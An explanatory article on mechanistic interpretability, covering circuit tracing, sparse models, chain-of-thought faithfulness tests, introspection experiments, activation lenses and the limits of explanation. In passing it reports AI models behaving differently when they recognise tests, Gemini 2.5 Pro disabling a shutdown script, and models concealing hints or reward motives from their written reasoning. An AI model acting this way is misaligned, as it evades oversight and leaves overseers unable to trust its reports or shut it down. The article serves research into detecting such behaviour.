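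To see how often labels mislead, the researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to. A feature's meaning therefore depends partly on what the model does with it, as with the neuron that adds "John".

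Some interventions also failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for unfamiliar names that help it decline to answer questions about people it does not know. Activating these features while the model processed a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan was not enough to make it decline. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

An outside group got mixed results on a smaller model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire also found features that promote larger numbers, but some did so regardless of the starting year. For example, one could promote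 62 even when the war began in 1790. The transcoder's features are relevant, but they appear to divide the computation differently from the neurons.

### Training a network to be readable

These methods all try to untangle a finished network, but developers can also train a network so that there is less to untangle. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they set most of the weights in each table to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that rate, a neuron that could read 2,048 numbers would use about two of them.

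One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron detects that it is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

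This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. Ablating everything outside the circuits confirmed that they were sufficient, and ablating only the circuits confirmed that they were necessary.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao told MIT Technology Review that the model was at best as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018.

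Developers are unlikely to replace a leading model with a sparse one that costs 100 times as much to run, but the method could still help if a sparse model can be used to explain an ordinary one. In a preliminary attempt, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. Changing a feature in the sparse model could then change the ordinary model's behaviour in the expected way.

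### Complete or useful understanding

For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer entire networks, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Because of the difficulties above, two of the largest teams now put more effort into partial understanding that helps with particular problems. Barez and colleagues call these two approaches ambitious and pragmatic interpretability.

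Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. It gives several reasons:

- Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding.
- Highly capable AI may arrive fairly soon, so work that helps with current problems deserves priority.
- Researchers can easily fool themselves about progress unless they test their methods on tasks with measurable results.

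The last reason comes from the DeepMind team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 making its autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. It says it learned far more from practical comparisons like the one with probes.

Its main example of useful partial understanding is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also opens Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. The researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The misbehaviour rate then rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test, and autoencoders did no better than this simpler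 method.

Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, and the model then always complied.

Anthropic's team gave the reasons for its own shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wants to explain misbehaviour that includes attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team also worries about unwritten reasoning, and there is evidence from recent models to support that concern. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This increases the need for tools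 that read activations directly. One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have modified to show the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

The main argument for complete reverse-engineering is that it could reveal problems nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers could look for a direction that represented being tested because they already suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching explicit thoughts about lying, yet miss strategic deception. A full account of the mechanism would show what such a detector responds to. It might also help people anticipate problems in models not yet built, which testingthewaters recalls was the original hope.

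A reader who replied to DeepMind's post argued more broadly that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Researchers who choose only projects with a foreseeable benefit may therefore miss the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and that part of the field should pursue curiosity-driven work. But it argues that such work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, so the next researcher should probably choose something practical.

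The two sides also disagree about whether complete understanding is achievable. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. Cammarata is more hopeful, partly because AI agents can now run experiments on a large scale, which could remove much of the manual work that limited Wang and colleagues to one kind of sentence. But the evidence from Tigges and colleagues is mostly about what individual neurons do, whereas the success rate of one prompt in four is for whole computations. That rate also dates from March 2025, so it doesn't measure what current tools can do. A similar count that used neurons as the units and prompts chosen in advance would test Cammarata's optimism more fairly than another set of successful examples.

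## Can a model explain itself?

A language model can give a convincing explanation of how it reached an answer without having any information about its own computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model could have learned to do the same from the many such explanations in its training data.

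Three other sources might do better: the reasoning a model writes before it answers, its replies to questions about its internal state, and tools that translate activations into words. For each, we need to know whether the words describe the computation or only sound plausible. The best evidence comes from changing either the words or the computation and seeing whether the other changes too.

### Planting a hint

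Many current models write a long chain of reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether it leaves out something that mattered, researchers plant a hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, this time with a hint that favours a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. If the answer switches to that option, the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

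In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Hints in the text changed the model's answer in about a third of runs, or 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader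 definition of acknowledgement.

The definition matters a great deal. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and used a panel of three models only if it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
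| A professor prefers this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases Sonnet did not classify the professor's opinion as a stated reason for the answer. A mention alone is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

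The 35.5% may be too low, because some answers probably switched by accident. In a sixth condition, Young only reordered the options, and 186 answers switched to the target. If accidental switches were equally common with the "earlier conversation" hint, they would make up 186 of its 650 cases. In those cases there would have been no influence to acknowledge, and leaving them out would raise the rate to about 50%.

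Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Written reasoning can also include steps that the answer did not depend on. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models for this by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't need those steps. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

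Researchers can also compare written reasoning with a traced circuit. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a suggested answer to a hard problem. The model wrote a justification for an incorrect solution, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Without a suggestion, it described using a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

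Models' explanations can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a different argument each time. A single contradiction could be a mistake, but a regular pattern suggests that the model settled on "yes" before producing its argument. Explanations from models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

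Written reasoning deserves more trust when a model cannot solve the task without it. A model can follow a hint in one step, but a long calculation may require written intermediate results. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning. This reason for trust weakens as models solve harder problems without writing out the steps, which is why the late-2026 reports about Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra matter. Even incomplete reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour, as Baker and colleagues have argued. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is poor evidence that the motive played no part.

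### Asking about an inserted concept

To test whether a model can report on its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic first published in October 2025, solved this problem by inserting a known concept:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
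2. Tell the model that researchers may insert thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model processes the question and replies.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Requiring the report to come first excluded cases in which a model inferred the insertion from its own output. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an inserted thought.

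Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 and the other commercial Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Models with only pre-training succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

Researchers have to choose the question carefully. If they asked what the model was thinking about, a vector that made "bread" more probable would produce the right answer. Answering whether it detects an inserted thought requires a further step. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agree. But Lindsey warns that the model may have invented other details, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

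In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write that word. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This is good evidence that the answer depended on earlier activations and not just on the text. It also shows that such a report can be wrong, because the model had not chosen the word.

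Other groups have found similar effects in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 replication by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probabilities models gave to possible replies showed signs of detection, even though the replies usually contained denials. The paper also cites a finding that models could not reliably distinguish inserted activations from matched changes to the text.

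This finding suggests a simpler explanation for correct reports. A model might detect that something is unusual without identifying its source, then name the concept because the vector makes that word more probable. Lindsey also accepts that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised.

Training can make such reports much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a 2026 experiment in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect insertions and name the inserted concepts. The models detected up to 95.5% of insertions and named 71.2% of the concepts, including concepts they had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Models can therefore learn to report inserted vectors, but the experiment doesn't show that they can report how they add two numbers.

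### From a vector to a word

Lenses read activations without asking the model anything. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding table, W_U, to the residual stream h at an earlier layer instead of the last one:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · h)

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If the stream at some layer is (2, 1), the logit lens gives "cat" 73%. But if later layers usually swap the two numbers, the final stream will be (1, 2) and "dog" will get 73%.

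The Jacobian lens corrects for changes like this. It uses a table J, which records how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier stream changes slightly:

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here norm is the usual rescaling step. In the example, J would swap the two numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) estimate J by averaging over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions in each. The resulting words are therefore those an activation tends to promote across many contexts, immediately or later in the text, and not just the next word in one sentence.

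For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

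The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not prove that the model used the intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

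The lens reads only part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space and define it as whatever a small number of lens directions can represent together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations but strongly affects what models report. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Changing only the J-space part of the concept's representation put a different item among the five most probable answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the rest of the representation did so in 5%.

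Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to a "global workspace", which in one neuroscience theory makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The paper gives the example that people can describe a plan to go shopping but control their posture mostly without being aware of it. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

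Some of what a model does never goes through this workspace. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right length, but the line length appeared in the lens only when a question required it. A model may therefore be able to report a fact when asked, even though its ordinary behaviour uses that fact through a separate route.

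The lens shows only single tokens, so "photo" might be part of a longer word. Its output is also hard to interpret in the earliest layers.

### From a vector to a sentence

Other tools use a language model to describe an activation in full sentences. Patchscopes (2024) gives a model a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study. The pattern encourages the model to name what that activation represents. But the model was not trained on transplanted activations, so it may distort their content.

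LatentQA trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. For instance, the activation might come from a prompt that asks for a tone of triumphant hubris, and the question might be how the assistant will reply. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, extend this approach with more varied training tasks, including reconstructing the text an activation came from.

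Such a model can give correct answers for the wrong reason. Suppose it receives the activation at "the" in "Thanks for all the". It might recover those four words, recognise the title of Adams's novel from its own training, and answer that the original model was recalling a book. It would give the same answer even if the original model had used only a general pattern. Barez and colleagues report that shortcuts like this are severe and common in existing tools.

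In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't need correct answers for training. One model describes an activation h in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training minimises

loss = average of |h − activation rebuilt from the description|²

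Both models first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction of the activation. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being a good explanation. The second model starts as a copy of the original model's layers up to the one under study, so it could recompute the activation from a description that just quoted the whole input. The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable.

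The strongest evidence comes from editing the descriptions. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a note that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. The edit changed only the reward and not the number to give, so it seems to have altered information that the model used to choose its answer.

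### Four checks on a self-report

Barez and colleagues propose four ways to check a model's account of itself:

1. **Intervention.** If a model reports that some information determined its answer, removing or replacing that information should change the answer.
2. **Agreement with other methods.** Probes, circuits and other tools should find what the model describes.
3. **Consistency.** The account should stay the same when the question is reworded or the model answers again.
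4. **Calibration.** Of the accounts a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should match what it actually computed.

Consistency is the easiest to check but the least informative. A model that always describes carrying the 1 passes the check, even though its circuit does something else. Calibration is more informative but requires knowing the true mechanism in many cases, which researchers rarely do.

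Checking whether different methods agree is more practical. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Natural-language descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the earlier result had influenced the answer more than the tool's result had. Intervention provides stronger evidence because it tests causes directly. But even a successful intervention shows only that the reported information mattered, not that the account was complete.

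These checks test only what a model reports, so they cannot show that it left nothing out. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose researchers insert a concept in half of all trials and, in line with the results for Opus 4.1, the model reports it in 20% of those trials and never reports one otherwise. Every report would be correct, but 44% of the trials without a report would still contain an inserted concept.

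## How can an explanation be tested, and is there a limit to what people can understand?

Readable labels and good scores are weak evidence for an explanation if a method also produces them when there is nothing to explain. One check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on saliency maps, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran it on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

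### Readable features in a random network

Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced each table of trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the activations of these random models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each dictionary entry. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry.

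In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when, as a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

A likely reason is that text is already made of sparse, meaningful units. A random network turns the word "Colorado" into a meaningless list of numbers, but the list is similar each time the word appears, so an autoencoder can learn an entry that is active at "Colorado" and almost nowhere else. Labeling that entry "Colorado" is accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about Colorado. Heap and colleagues offer a similar explanation but leave open whether random networks only preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

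The dictionaries did differ in the range of tokens their entries responded to. In the random networks, most entries at every layer responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract features. The dictionaries for the trained networks had captured something learned that the usual scores did not measure.

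The problem is not universal. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Earlier researchers also extracted much more structure from trained models of board games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random network alongside their results.

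### Two readings of one network

Researchers can test an explanation more strictly by changing the inside of a network than by labelling its parts. In an interchange intervention, which is a form of patching, they check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

This test can separate exclusive-or networks that agree on all four training cases. If a network counts its inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0) should be interchangeable, so copying h₁ from one run to the other should change nothing. That is true of the textbook network. A network that works by subtraction might instead compute

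h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

On (0, 1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. If we replace h₁ with its value of 1 from the run on (1, 0), the output becomes 2 instead of 1, so the counting explanation is wrong for this network.

However, more than one explanation can pass. We could also read the textbook network as a pair of logic gates, in which h₁ means "at least one input is on", h₂ means "both are on", and the output means "at least one but not both". Interchanges can produce six combinations of h₁ and h₂:

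| h₁ | h₂ | Output | At least one but not both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | No |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

If any output above zero counts as "yes", the logic-gate and counting explanations both predict every row correctly. Only the exact sizes of the outputs favour the counting explanation.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed the possible explanations of a small network trained on exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from algorithms and looked for them inside the network, but several algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

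Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network nevertheless has one true explanation, which consists of the computations it performs on its own internal representations. They require an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer, which rules out many accounts that match only its outputs. But they accept that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. At yes-or-no precision, the counting and logic-gate readings match the hidden units equally well, and which one is better depends on whether the user needs the exact outputs.

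Preferring the smallest circuit does not always settle which explanation to accept, partly because researchers can use a poor test of smallness. Suppose three parts add 1, 5 and −5 to a score, and the answer is right if the total is between 0.5 and 2. The total is 1. Removing any single part changes it to 0, −4 or 6, so every part looks essential, even though the first part alone would be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several senses of "minimal" and describes a five-part circuit that passes a weak test although one part is enough. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found that a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal under the criteria Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2's name circuit, while containing a smaller circuit that also meets all three.

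### Five tests of the name circuit

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every explanation on five dimensions, because methods often do well on the one their inventors chose to report. The table applies these dimensions to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small.

| Dimension | What it asks | The name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts' importance scores match the effects of changing them? | Not always: the name movers directly raise the score for "Mary", but switching off all three costs only 5% |
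| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | The account omits the MLPs, which stayed on throughout |
| Stability | Do other random seeds and wordings give the same result? | Unknown across seeds, because the study covered one trained model |
| Causal validity | Are the parts sufficient, necessary and specific to the behaviour? | Sufficiency of 0.87; the rest is less clear |
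| Human interpretability | Do people predict the model better with the explanation than without it? | Wang and colleagues did not run a study with readers |

Causal validity has three formulas. Here "score" means the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

sufficiency = score with everything outside the circuit off / normal score

necessity = 1 − score with the circuit off / normal score

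specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's name score, so its sufficiency is 0.87. The necessity of the three name movers is only 0.05, because backup heads replace them when they are switched off. The circuit's induction heads probably have low specificity, because they can detect repeats in many other kinds of text. If switching them off changed the name score by 0.5 and the scores on other tasks by a total of 1.5, their specificity would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25.

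Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so this one does well, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The average also hides differences between sentences. A circuit that worked perfectly on 87 sentences and failed completely on 13 similar ones would score 0.87, the same as a circuit that recovered about 87% of the behaviour on every sentence. To detect this, they suggest counting the share of inputs on which the circuit has a meaningful effect. They also recommend comparing the circuit with random sets of components of the same size, here 26 of the model's 144 heads.

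Running all five tests takes a lot of resources, the thresholds for passing are partly arbitrary, and studies with people are slow. An explanation that researchers find clear may still be unclear to the doctors or engineers who have to use it.

### What a short description has to leave out

Some functions have no short and complete explanation, however good the tools are. For example, a function of ten yes-or-no inputs assigns yes or no to each of 1,024 input combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. A table of its answers describes any such function in 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of 1,000 bits or less, and each can specify only one function. So fewer than one function in 8 million has a complete description at least 24 bits shorter than its table.

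The same reasoning applies to a single network. If the shortest code for its function is a million bits long, a description of 10,000 bits must leave something out, because otherwise the description would be a shorter code. A short, complete description can exist only if the function has a simple structure.

Addition modulo 113 has a short, complete description, so one sentence can replace an 87,000-bit table of sums. The network in which Morris and colleagues stored 25.1 million bits of random text has no such description. Saying that it has memorised some strings is accurate, but a complete account would have to include the strings.

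Language models contain both kinds of content. Qiu and colleagues' code for describing a model took about one bit per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights might need 8 billion bits. At one bit per character, that is about as much information as 30,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*. This is only an upper limit. A much shorter code may exist, but no general procedure can find the shortest code for every function. Still, a complete description of a model that stores millions of separate facts can't fit in a few pages.

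A useful explanation need not be complete. We could explain how a model retrieves the capital of a state without listing all the capitals. The counting argument shows that such an explanation must omit something, but it doesn't show whether the omission matters. Leaving out the list of capitals matters little, but an explanation that omits a rare condition under which the model writes insecure code leaves out what an auditor most needs to know.

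### The cost of searching

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for MLPs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if those neurons alone produce the network's output. The whole network always qualifies, so the useful question is whether a small set does too.

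Trying every set of neurons is practical only for tiny networks. At a billion sets per second, a network with 50 neurons would take 13 days and one with 100 neurons would take about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for one input. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no method can quickly find one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

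| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that suffices for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a small circuit that suffices for every input | Probably harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a few neurons to patch so that chosen inputs give a desired output | NP-complete |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast |
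| Find a circuit that suffices for one input, and one neuron it cannot lose | Fast |

The hard tasks remain hard for networks with few layers. They also remain hard if the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest, under any of the five definitions of "approximately" that the team considered.

The last task in the table is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be small. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set just before the change still works, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential to it. With 2,048 neurons, this takes at most 2,048 trials. The set may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

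Popular tools for finding circuits similarly remove components one at a time when doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these tools are suited to the easier task, which would explain why their circuits often include unnecessary parts and fail on untested inputs.

Explanations in terms of inputs face similar limits. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction, meaning the fewest input values that guarantee it, is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are considered readable because a person can follow every step. The problem is harder still for neural networks.

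Bassan and colleagues studied a looser kind of explanation, a set of inputs that preserves the prediction with some minimum probability. Fixing more inputs can lower that probability, which makes small explanations harder to find. Suppose a lamp is on unless the first switch is on and the second is off, and both switches are now on. If we set both at random, the lamp is on 75% of the time. If we keep the first switch on and set only the second at random, it is on 50% of the time. With a required probability of 70%, the first switch alone fails as an explanation, but the empty set, which fixes neither switch, passes. A search that removes inputs one by one and stops at the first failure can therefore miss a smaller explanation.

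For one prediction, finding a set of inputs from which none can be dropped is NP-hard, even for decision trees. This difficulty disappears when the explanation covers the model's average behaviour. Averaged over all four settings of the switches, fixing the first raises the chance of getting the same result from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls as more inputs are fixed, so removing inputs one by one finds such a set. On a fixed dataset, this takes a reasonable time for any model that runs quickly. A bank could use this method to find which entries its model generally relies on, but a rejected applicant wants an explanation of one decision, which is harder to compute.

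### Are trained networks the hard cases?

These results concern worst cases. To prove that a task is hard, researchers show that some networks can encode a puzzle already known to be hard. Training might rarely or never produce such networks. Computers also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate the one-input circuit tasks into a standard logic problem that existing programs handle well.

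They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure but say that the evidence available in early 2025 suggests they don't. That evidence is mainly the uneven performance of existing tools, which could also mean that the tools are poor. Tigges and colleagues' results on individual neurons are more encouraging, but the hardness results concern combinations of parts.

A tool that quickly found the best circuits would still be of little use if nobody could understand what the circuits represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people cannot grasp, even with effort, good explanations and tools. *Explanatory optimism* is their name for the conjecture that people can understand everything important about how such a model behaves (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form). They don't argue that either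 form is true, only that interpretability research cannot succeed if even the weak form is false.

Some evidence supports the weak form. People have worked out how a network uses rotation to add numbers, how induction heads work, and how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". But researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they understood, so these successes do not show what share of a model is understandable.

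The strong form is hard to refute, because a researcher who can't understand a feature can always ask for more time or better tools. The weak form can be tested if researchers agree in advance on how much effort to make and how to measure success. Evidence against it would include features that people can't predict even after thorough teaching, although the features strongly affect a model's answers and appear in networks trained from different seeds. It would also be a warning sign if the share of behaviour that readable explanations reproduce stopped rising as tools improved, or fell as models became more capable.

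The largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons for one token, which shows that an explanation may be long. This is not evidence that models use concepts nobody can learn, because a long explanation can still consist of familiar concepts.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Mario Krenn, a physicist whose programs design experiments, worries about solutions that physicists can't understand. Physicists can test a design by simulating or building it, much as the proof checker Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. But if they don't know why the design works, they can't easily apply the idea to another experiment or recognise when it will fail.

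Researchers can use chess to study whether people can learn new concepts from a program that outplays them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered two lines of play and preferred one. For each concept, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

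v · activations along the preferred line ≥ v · activations along the rejected line

while using as few entries of v as possible. They kept only concepts that were better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. They also required that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations in other puzzles, which served as examples in place of verbal definitions. Finally, they solved a new set of puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

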